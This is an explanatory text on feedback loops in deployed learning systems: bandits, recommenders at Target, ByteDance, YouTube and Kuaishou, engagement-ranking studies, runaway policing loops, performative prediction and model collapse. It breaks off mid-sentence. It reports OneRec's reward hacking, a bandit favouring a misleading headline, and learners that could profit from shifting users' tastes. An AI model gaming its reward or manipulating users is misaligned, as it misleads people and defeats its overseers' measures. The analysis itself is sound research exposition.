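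One log is enough to evaluate a huge number of policies. The data required grow with the logarithm of the number of policies, rather than in proportion to it as in A/B tests. By Agarwal and colleagues' figures, the data from 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies. A learning algorithm can therefore search through policies that nobody has written down. In a replay of one day of MSN data, the learned policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, about a minute of traffic at a thousand requests a second, and finished the day 42% ahead.

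### A deployment in 2026

LinUCB is still in use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that the American retailer Target built to arrange product pages. It ranks 18 kinds of recommendation panel, such as "Users also Viewed", and shows the top seven. A click on a panel earns a reward of 1. The context is mainly facts about the product, including its category, price and brand group, with a few about the visitor's recent activity. The system makes a new ranking for each page but retrains only once a day, on a moving window of recent data.

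Target compared it with a fixed, rule-based order in an A/B test that ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic. On the website, click-through rose by 4.9% and the order rate by 2.8%. In the app, the gains were 2.4% and 0.23%. Rath and colleagues say all the results are statistically significant, but they don't give error ranges. The test also can't separate the benefit of continual learning from that of any reasonable personalized order, because the fixed order was the same for every product category.

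Personalization doesn't always help much. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) analyses bandits for push messages and finds that only the contextual policy beat random choice, but the achievable gain from personalization was approximately zero.

### The A/B testing platform as a slower loop

A company that runs A/B tests all year runs much the same loop as a bandit algorithm. The product versions are the options, a business metric is the reward, and staff or an automatic rule picks the version to keep. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes a typical test in which each version's share of traffic stays fixed until the test reaches a planned sample size, so all the exploration happens before a version is chosen.

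Small changes can add up. Suppose a company tests 500 changes a year and keeps 125 of them, each of which raises clicks by 0.2%. Clicks will rise by about 28% over the year (1.002<sup>125</sup> ≈ 1.28), even though nobody planned the product's overall direction. Real platforms run this many tests. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the home page of its mobile app alone.

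Spotify's reasons for not using ordinary bandits in these experiments are also reasons to doubt that A/B testing is equivalent to a bandit. Most bandits optimize a single metric. A recommender that plays only familiar songs might increase listening now but reduce the discovery of new music and, eventually, satisfaction. Spotify's A/B tests therefore include guardrail metrics, which can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the main metric. The company also cares whether people still use the service several weeks later, and a bandit can't learn from that until those weeks have passed.

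These differences make a platform slower and potentially more careful, but it still selects for versions that score well on its metrics and that its staff favor. Staff invent the versions, just as editors write the headlines that a bandit chooses from. Guardrails help only with harms that somebody thought to measure. One kind of loop can also run inside the other. Spotify treats each contextual bandit as one version in an A/B test, so the slower loop selects among faster ones. This matters if the bandits differ in how they influence users over time.

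### What a table of counts leaves out

A bandit algorithm has no model of the world and doesn't plan. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of McGill University course slides, calls the bandit problem the simplest in reinforcement learning, with one action, an immediate reward and no need to work out which earlier action caused a later result. The two-headline system stores four numbers, none of which represents what the headlines mean, what readers already know, or what happens after they click. LinUCB stores more about readers, but its weights only predict clicks, and they would be the same whether people clicked because an article helped them or because its headline misled them.

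Suppose somebody adds a third headline, "Your bus pass may soon be worthless", which is misleading and has a 9% click rate. Once epsilon-greedy has learned that rate, it will show the headline on about 93% of visits. By the definition of regret, each view of the accurate bus-fare headline now counts as a loss of 0.03. Here, an algorithm working as designed achieves very low regret by misleading nearly everybody.

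An editor could delete the misleading headline, or an engineer could change the reward so that a click counts only if the reader stays for thirty seconds. If 40% of readers stay after clicking on the misleading headline and 90% after clicking on the bus-fare one, their scores become 3.6% and 5.4%. The same algorithm will then move most of its traffic back to the bus-fare headline.

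## How do recommender systems learn from live engagement?

Unlike a headline-testing bandit, which picks from a handful of options, a video service picks from millions for each person who opens it. It can't try them all, so it has to estimate how someone will react to one video from how people reacted to other videos. Large recommenders make these estimates with neural networks, but their loop has the same five steps as before: act, log, score, update and release.

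Suppose someone on a short-video app watches all of a clip about repairing a bicycle brake and, two days later, buys the brake pads it advertised.

### Choosing the clip

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has less than half a second to answer each one, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A large network can't score every video in that time, so recommenders have traditionally worked in stages.

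The retrieval stage uses quick methods to cut the catalogue down to a list of candidates. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the candidates on X (formerly Twitter) are posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a model finds elsewhere on the platform.

In the ranking stage, a slower model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. With made-up numbers, two clips might compare like this:

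| Clip | Finishes (weight 1) | Likes (weight 2) | Comments (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake repair | 40% | 6% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Cyclist and driver arguing | 35% | 4% | 8% | 1.23 |

The argument clip wins easily. If the company lowers the weight on comments from 10 to 1, the brake clip wins by 0.53 to 0.51, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. The weights reflect a decision about what the service should promote, and staff usually set them by hand. The OneRec team says that Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals and that tuning the weights manually is difficult and inaccurate.

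### From a view to new weights

Suppose the company uses the lower weight and the viewer gets the brake clip. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in detail what could happen next. They built the Monolith recommender at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and it ran in a product called BytePlus Recommend.

Monolith used two queues, one to log the information behind each recommendation and one to log the user's actions. Records could arrive out of order, so each request had a unique key. A program called the joiner used these keys to match each action to its recommendation, and each match produced a training example.

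The purchase arrives two days late, and the joiner couldn't keep every unmatched record in memory for that long. It moved older records to disk and searched there when a late action came in. This keeps the purchase from being lost, but the model still learns from it two days after learning that the viewer finished the clip.

Most recommendations get no response, so Monolith discarded many of the records of ignored recommendations to keep them from swamping the others. Training on the remaining records makes the model overestimate how often people respond. If one view in a hundred leads to a click, and the system keeps only a tenth of the views without a click, clicks make up about 9% of the remaining records. Monolith corrected for this when it served recommendations. In this example, dividing the predicted odds by ten would bring the estimate back to 1%.

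Training then changed two kinds of weights. Each user and each video had its own list of numbers, called an embedding, while the rest of the network was shared. A record of the brake clip would change the embeddings for that viewer and that clip, and slightly adjust the shared weights.

Monolith trained and served its model on separate machines. The model took up several terabytes, so copying all of it every minute was impractical. Monolith tracked which embeddings had changed and sent only those to the serving machines, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings would come to about 400 megabytes. The shared weights change more slowly, so Monolith sent them once a day, when traffic was lowest.

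By mid-afternoon, users were therefore getting recommendations from a mixture of embeddings a minute or so old and shared weights from the night before, a combination that didn't correspond to any single moment in training. Monolith backed up its training machines only once a day, and Liu and colleagues found that this caused almost no loss of quality when a machine failed. But ByteDance probably had no saved copy of most of the versions that users encountered, which would make it hard to test one of them later.

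### Does it help to update more often?

Liu and colleagues tried different transfer intervals on a public dataset covering seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into pieces and tested the model on each piece before training on it. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ad that got a click above a randomly chosen ad that didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

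A model that stopped learning after the fifth day had an average AUC of about 79.4%. Updating about every five hours raised it to 79.66%, hourly updates to 79.78%, and half-hourly updates to 79.80%. Hourly updates gave most of the benefit on this dataset, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible.

In a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC over ordinary batch training by between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. That is at least about thirty times the relative gain in the simulation. Such a large difference is hard to interpret without knowing how out of date the batch-trained model was.

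Both tests isolate the effect of continual updating by comparing a model that kept learning with one that didn't, but they measure only how accurately each model predicts clicks.

### Learning from an older version's recommendations

No matter how often a recommender updates, much of its data comes from recommendations that other versions made. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem at YouTube. The model it describes was one of many that supplied candidates to a separate ranking model. It trained continuously on events less than a day old, but its weights changed many times between releases, so the version making recommendations was older than the one in training. It also learned from the recommendations of very different systems.

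For a viewer whose history the network summarizes as s, the policy gives each video a a probability, π(a|s). After a recommendation, the REINFORCE algorithm changes the network's weights, θ, in proportion to

R × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction to change the weights so that video *a* is more likely to be recommended to viewers like this one. R is the reward. YouTube gave no immediate reward for a video nobody clicked on, and added up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video could get credit for what the viewer went on to watch. In a simple bandit, a headline gets credit only for its own click.

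The formula is correct only for on-policy data. If an older policy showed one video a hundred times as often as another, the new policy gets a hundred times as many pushes towards it. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where β(a|s) is the probability that the older policies would have shown the video. The Decision Service weighted clicks in a similar way, using logged probabilities. YouTube had several recommenders running at once, some of which made no random choices, so Chen and colleagues trained part of the network to estimate β instead.

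They demonstrate the problem in a simulation with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward equals its number. The old policy chooses low-reward items more often, with item 1 chosen ten times as often as item 10. Without the correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. Item 10 then gets only about 4.5% of the recommendations, and items 5 and 6 get the most. With the correction, the new policy learns to choose item 10 every time.

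This creates another difficulty, because YouTube shows a page of videos, and a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one video is poor at filling the other places. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update again, by

K × (1 − π(a|s))<sup>K−1</sup>

where K is roughly the number of places to fill. They used K = 16. For a video with a probability of 0.1%, this makes the update almost 16 times larger. At a probability of 20%, the video is already very likely to appear somewhere on the page, and the multiplier falls to about 0.56, which leaves room for other videos to rise.

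Very rare videos can still produce huge corrections, so YouTube capped the ratio of π to β at about 20. When it raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, perhaps because the policy learned too much from a few lucky recommendations.

In live experiments lasting several days each, correcting for the older policies nearly tripled the share of candidates that came from outside the most frequently nominated videos. Watching time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more. Adding the correction for whole pages then raised watching time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%, and the researchers presented this as an improvement too. Both changes may have been good for viewers, but the two metrics moved differently, and neither measures enjoyment.

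These gains can't be added together. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improved system became the control for the next experiment. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of continual updating, since both versions in each comparison kept training and differed only in the training rule or the exploration.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a recommender trained entirely on records from another policy. It multiplies the ratios for several consecutive recommendations, whereas YouTube used the ratio for one recommendation at a time.

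### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have begun to replace the separate stages with one large network. Kuaishou's OneRec gives every video a code of three numbers and generates the code for the next video much as a language model generates words. A second network, the reward model, combines the predicted likes, comments, viewing and other actions into one score for each viewer and video. When staff train the reward model, they still choose how much weight each action gets, as in the older design.

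After its initial training, OneRec keeps learning from live data, partly by learning to predict the videos that people watched for longest. For 1% of the users in that data, it also generates 512 candidate recommendations per user. A reward model scores these candidates, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The OneRec team tested the system for a week on 5% of the traffic in Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. By itself, the new model matched the old system on time spent in the app, but likes fell by 2.0% in one feed and 2.6% in the other. When the system also used the reward model to choose among the generated candidates, time spent rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes rose too. A 0.54% increase is about 19 seconds for someone who uses the app for an hour a day, but Kuaishou treats even 0.1% as statistically significant. It expanded OneRec to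 about a quarter of all requests. The test doesn't show how much continual updating contributed, because OneRec replaced the whole design at once.

The team found evidence of mild reward hacking: OneRec's scores from the reward model improved faster than the time users spent in the app. Training OneRec on candidates from its own current version, instead of from an earlier fixed version, raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.6%, but the gain in actual time spent rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team also found that, without additional filtering, OneRec showed far more videos from "viral content farms", which mostly repackage other people's clips. When the team reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a target, they appeared 9.59% less often, with no loss of watching time.

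The next version, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), can learn directly from what users do. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched others of similar length. The top quarter of each batch by this measure counts as +1, pressing "dislike" counts as −1, and training ignores everything else. The team argues that real feedback avoids reward hacking. It does avoid errors in the reward model, but a misleading clip can still earn +1 if people keep watching to see what it promised.

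One OneRec-V2 experiment tested the effect of training a recommender on responses to its own recommendations. One version learned only from responses to the older recommender's choices. A second version also learned from responses to OneRec's choices, including its own, with about the same amount of data overall. In the main app, the first version increased time spent by 0.165% over the original OneRec, and the second increased it by 0.227%. Comments fell by 5.0% with the first version and rose by 6.4% with the second. Both versions learned from live feedback, so the comparison isolates the effect of which recommender's choices users were responding to.

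Kuaishou has taken the approach further in shopping. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for more than 400 million daily users that trains its retrieval model using the ranking model's predictions about those users as the reward.

X still runs retrieval and ranking as separate stages. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company published its ranking code on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk promised to release new code every four weeks. The ranker is a neural network adapted from the Grok-1 language model, and its final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. In May, xAI added a program that runs the whole process from retrieval to ranking.

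The release helps outsiders understand how X scores a post, but code for running the model can't show how often X changes the weights. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI cautions in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X released only part of its code and that Grok's role in choosing posts remains unclear.

### What field studies have tested

Researchers can test whether ranking by engagement affects people by comparing it with a feed that doesn't rank by engagement. Such studies often come up in arguments about continual updating, but to test whether updating affects people, researchers would have to compare a ranker that keeps learning with a frozen copy of the same ranker.

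A feed can adapt to someone even if the model's weights aren't changing. OneRec receives each viewer's 20 most recent interactions as input, so even a copy with frozen weights could show ten more clips about bicycles after someone watches the brake clip.

Milli and colleagues studied ranking by engagement. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order so that the order didn't reveal which timeline a tweet came from.

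The researchers report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

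Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. In Twitter's own A/B tests, ranking had made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, the ranking seems to have increased use of the service by showing people tweets they said they didn't want.

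Ranking by stated preferences might not be a complete solution. When Milli and colleagues ranked the collected tweets by what people said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger selection might do better.

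The audit isolates the effect of ranking at one point in time, so it can't show whether Twitter's updates were making the timeline better or worse. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey.

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election measured people's attitudes over a longer period. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two platforms' ranking algorithms changed affective polarization, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. They found no significant effect when they measured it between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion paper on reshared posts found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

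These results are compatible with the Twitter audit, which asked about feelings straight after each tweet. A tweet can briefly make someone think worse of their opponents without changing their attitudes months later. The Facebook and Instagram experiment is better evidence on lasting attitudes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the algorithm either. It measured the effect of having the ranking algorithm at all, which includes any effect of changes to the algorithm during the experiment.

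Both studies also compare people on a platform that engagement ranking had already shaped. If angry posts get more attention, users may learn to write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Ranking also influences whom people follow. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, this gradually changes the chronological timeline they used as a baseline. Comparing the two timelines could therefore miss part of the algorithm's effect.

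A trial to test the effect of updating would have a similar problem. A company could give one group of users a frozen ranker for three months, let the other group's ranker keep learning, and survey both. But authors would still respond to what the larger audience saw, and the frozen group would read what they wrote. Assigning whole regions or language communities to the same ranker would reduce this problem, but the trial would need many more users to detect the same effect.

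## When do a model's outputs distort its own training data?

A recommender helps create the data it learns from, and it can distort that data in three ways. It determines what gets logged, so a news site collects no data on how readers respond to headlines it never shows. It can also change the people whose behaviour it measures. If it generates text or images, its output can end up in its own training data. A real system can have all three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

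### Choosing what to observe

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The patrols find crime in the places they visit, and those discoveries go into the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn model from probability theory.

Suppose a town has one patrol and two districts, A and B. An urn starts with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning the software draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The fraction of black balls is both the software's estimate of B's share of the crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to B.

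Ensign and colleagues want each district to receive police in proportion to its crime. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, then B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. Suppose the urn already has exactly that mixture. B gets slightly more patrols than A, and each of them is also slightly more likely to find something, so B's higher crime rate counts twice. B's share of the new balls is

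(0.524 × 0.11) / (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) ≈ 54.8%

which pushes the urn past the correct mixture. At any mixture, B's share of the new balls is higher than its share of the balls already there. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start.

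The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. In this example, the number of black balls has to grow about 2,000-fold (2<sup>11</sup>) to halve the ratio of red balls to black, because each new ball changes the mixture less than the one before. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up, as does discarding old records.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, California. They started it with past police records from the two districts that had the most incidents, and used estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. On those estimates, one district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. To imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial policing program, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share of the patrols moved towards 100%.

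The software can correct the distortion by accounting for how often the police visited each district. Suppose a patrol spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. If the software keeps a random 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, it has about 9 and 9.9, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11. It could also keep every record and divide each count by the probability of a visit, giving 100 and 110. The Decision Service used this method, called inverse propensity weighting, for clicks. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the correct split. The researchers also corrected a version of PredPol by filtering the records that went into it, without changing the program, although its estimates remained noisy.

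A headline-testing tool that divides clicks by views makes a similar correction automatically. The urn goes wrong because it compares raw counts, as if both districts had received the same number of patrols.

Residents' crime reports don't depend on where patrols go, so including them weakens the feedback loop. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving reports and patrol discoveries equal weight would lower B's share in the 10% and 11% example to 53.6%, close to the correct figure. But the formula assumes that the rates of both reports and discoveries match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their repairs might not work without this assumption. Weighting also corrects only for how often officers visit a district, so any bias in what they choose to record there would remain.

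Recommenders have a similar problem. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed, so any change in their choices had to come from the recommendations and the supply of items. Users relied mostly on their own preferences but favoured items near the top of the list. The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

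When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained every round after the first ten, the overlap kept growing, but users didn't benefit correspondingly more from their choices. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained systems also started with less data from before any recommendations. Still, when Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting the data, the overlap fell and users got more value from their choices, which fits the policing result.

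### Changing what it measures

Weighting the data can't undo a change in the people themselves, because the new measurements are correct. If a bank expects a customer to default and charges them a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

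They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people they apply to. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

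Suppose a video service predicts how many hours a week its viewers will watch, and uses the prediction, θ, to decide how many episodes to queue for them. A longer queue makes people watch more, so they average 1 + 0.5θ hours. It also makes their hours vary less, with a variance of 1 − 0.25θ. The loss for a viewer who watches y hours is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)².

For any fixed set of viewers, the best single prediction is their average viewing time. If the service starts by predicting 0 hours, viewers watch for 1 hour on average, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. Viewers respond by watching for 1.5 hours on average. The next predictions are 1.5 and 1.75, and later predictions keep approaching 2. At 2, the prediction matches the average, so retraining changes nothing. The variance is then 0.5, and the loss is half of that, 0.25.

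A prediction of 2.5 would do better. Viewers would average 2.25 hours, so the prediction would be 0.25 too high, but the variance would fall to 0.375. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½[(1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 − 0.25θ]

which has its minimum at θ = 2.5, where it is about 0.219. Predicting too much pays off because it makes the viewers easier to predict. Retraining misses this opportunity because each round takes the latest data as given, though a learner that could exploit its own influence would have a reason to take it.

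Neither solution accounts for what is good for the viewers. At the stable prediction, they watch twice as much as they did when the prediction was 0. An engineer who compares predictions with outcomes will find that the predictions are exactly right on average.

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other. A response has sensitivity ε if changing θ by some amount never shifts the distribution by more than ε times that amount. Two other numbers describe the loss. It always curves upwards by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. If

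ε < γ/β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

When the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold sensitivity is 1. In the viewing example, the sensitivity is about 0.5 for predictions between 0 and 3, and each round halves the prediction's distance from 2. The table shows what happens if the variance stays fixed and only the response of the average changes.

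| Times retrained | Average is 1 + 0.5θ | Average is 1 + θ | Average is 1 + 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 25.96 |

With a sensitivity of 1.2, each step is 1.2 times as large as the last. The equation still has a stable point, at −5, but retraining moves away from it. With real viewers, the growth would eventually stop, but only when the service had taken up all their free time.

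Retraining can also fail to settle because no stable prediction exists. For example, an app might predict the probability of a traffic jam on a bridge. If the figure is below one half, everybody drives there and the bridge jams; otherwise, everybody stays away and it is clear. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, as in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples.

The condition on ε is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still settle. For example, if a longer queue changed how much viewers differed but not the average, the sensitivity could be high and retraining would still settle after one round. The condition is also hard to apply to neural networks, whose loss doesn't usually curve upwards everywhere as the weights change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) handles this partly by treating the data as a response to the model's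 predictions instead of its weights. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasizes that the original guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that an online algorithm converges to performative stability, no matter how the data respond to it, if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Ordinary retraining doesn't always meet this condition, as the bridge shows. No single prediction for the bridge is stable, so the stable outcome can presumably be a mixture of models. Even a system with this guarantee could settle on a prediction that is accurate because of its effect on people.

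The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, D(θ), regardless of history. But someone who formed a viewing habit last year may react differently to the same queue today. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests persist and change with every recommendation. Its recommender had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. For some items, a click slightly increased the user's interest and an ignored recommendation slightly reduced it, so small differences could grow.

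Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its recommendations to five items. A recommender given the user's exact interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling or UCB, which had to learn them from clicks. Adding small random errors to this recommender sped up the change, apparently because the errors uncovered items that reinforced the user's interests more strongly, while larger errors slowed it. The best remedy was to keep exploring and keep adding new items, at least in proportion to the time elapsed, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

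The simulation is useful for comparing recommenders, but it isn't evidence that people's interests escalate like this, because Jiang and colleagues built the reinforcement into their simulated user.

Selective observation and influence can also occur together. A bank's decisions may affect whether customers can repay, but the bank sees repayments only from people who received a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that decision-makers often can't sample all of D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying model θ, even though retraining requires it. The bank would have to correct for the missing applicants just to learn how its current model has affected people.

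### Training on its own output

If a language model writes a site's headlines and the next version trains on them, errors can pass from one version to the next even if no reader reacts to the headlines. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this deterioration model collapse. Early on, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

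Sampling alone can distort the training data when a model learns from its own outputs. Suppose one headline in a thousand contains a pun, and each version learns perfectly from 1,000 headlines that the previous version wrote. There is about a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that a batch contains no puns. When that happens, no later version will ever write one. Other rare kinds of headline disappear in the same way until only one kind is left. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for the bell curve. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples of the previous generation's output, the variance shrinks to zero. Real networks add other errors because they can't represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect.

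The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. For each generation, they took a pretrained model and trained it further on the previous generation's output. Later generations performed worse, though they still learned part of the task. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. Those models made ten passes through the data rather than five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

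Most of these early experiments threw away earlier data after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real datasets usually accumulate instead, with new synthetic data joining the original human data. They compare the two cases for linear regression, where C is the error of a model trained once on real data. After n generations,

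error if new data replace old = C × n

error if data accumulate = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < C × π²/6

The bound in the second formula is about 1.64 times C. After ten generations, the error is 10C under the first formula and 1.55C under the second. After a hundred, it is 100C and 1.63C. Accumulation helps because the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data at that point, so its random errors affect the model 1/*i* as much and add 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

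Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it kept performance the same or improved it. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with synthetic datasets that grew just as quickly. Performance still declined, but more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered as well as having more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models preserved a starting dataset rather than human writing.

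Accumulation was less successful with images of faces. Errors still increased, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that an earlier study with a different model and a much smaller dataset found rapid deterioration even when data accumulated.

Later results seem to conflict partly because researchers use "collapse" for different things. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, it means error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of real data, and finds that the mixture generally remains worse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Both results can be true, since an error that stays at 1.64C is bounded but still 64% higher than it would have been without the synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* also finds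 that larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood, a common statistical method, can avoid collapse when data accumulates, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof requires standard assumptions and enough samples in each round, and the paper constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats the amount of human data needed as an open question and cites evidence that adding a small fixed proportion isn't enough. Shumailov and colleagues' good result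 with 10% therefore doesn't make that proportion safe for other models.

These experiments leave out the users, who in an update loop help decide which outputs the next version learns from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering as a question for future work. Filtering adds information from outside the model, so it could remove a list of jackrabbits from the training data. But a filter based on clicks would also remove accurate headlines that nobody clicked on.

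### When a loop settles, drifts or runs away

All three columns of the viewing table follow the same rule:

next prediction = b + m × current prediction

Here m is how much the data move when the prediction changes by one unit. The loop settles if m is between −1 and 1. If m is 1, the prediction drifts by b in every round. If m is above 1, the prediction moves in one direction by increasing amounts, and if m is below −1, it swings back and forth by increasing amounts. Jiang and colleagues derive the same conditions for a user's interest in an item that a recommender keeps showing, under a simple linear model of how interest changes.

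In practice, m probably varies from person to person. It might be 0.5 for somebody who watches two hours a week and 1.2 for somebody who watches twenty. Retraining would then converge for the light viewer and diverge for the heavy one, and an average across all viewers could hide the difference.

Random errors can build up even when m is small, because every round adds new ones. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression example, replacing the data adds C to the error in each generation, so the error keeps growing. If the data accumulate instead, the additions shrink quickly enough for the total error to stay bounded.

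Deployed systems have good reasons not to keep all their past data, though. A moving window of recent data, like Target's, lets a system respond when tastes change. But if the system trains on its own output, the window also discards the original data that would limit collapse. One compromise is to keep a permanent set of human examples and use a window for everything else.

Keeping all the data doesn't solve the problem of selective observation. In the basic policing urn, no ball is ever removed, yet in the long run every patrol goes to B. As the loop settles on this wrong answer, fewer records arrive from A that could correct it. Better records from A would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the urn, such as residents' reports or a fixed number of randomly assigned patrols, and the software would still have to weight them correctly.

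## Can a short-sighted learner come to change its users?

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by changing their tastes to something easier to supply. A myopic learner, one trained to improve only the immediate result of each action, seems to have nothing to gain from changing people's tastes.

In reinforcement learning, training usually tries to increase a total such as

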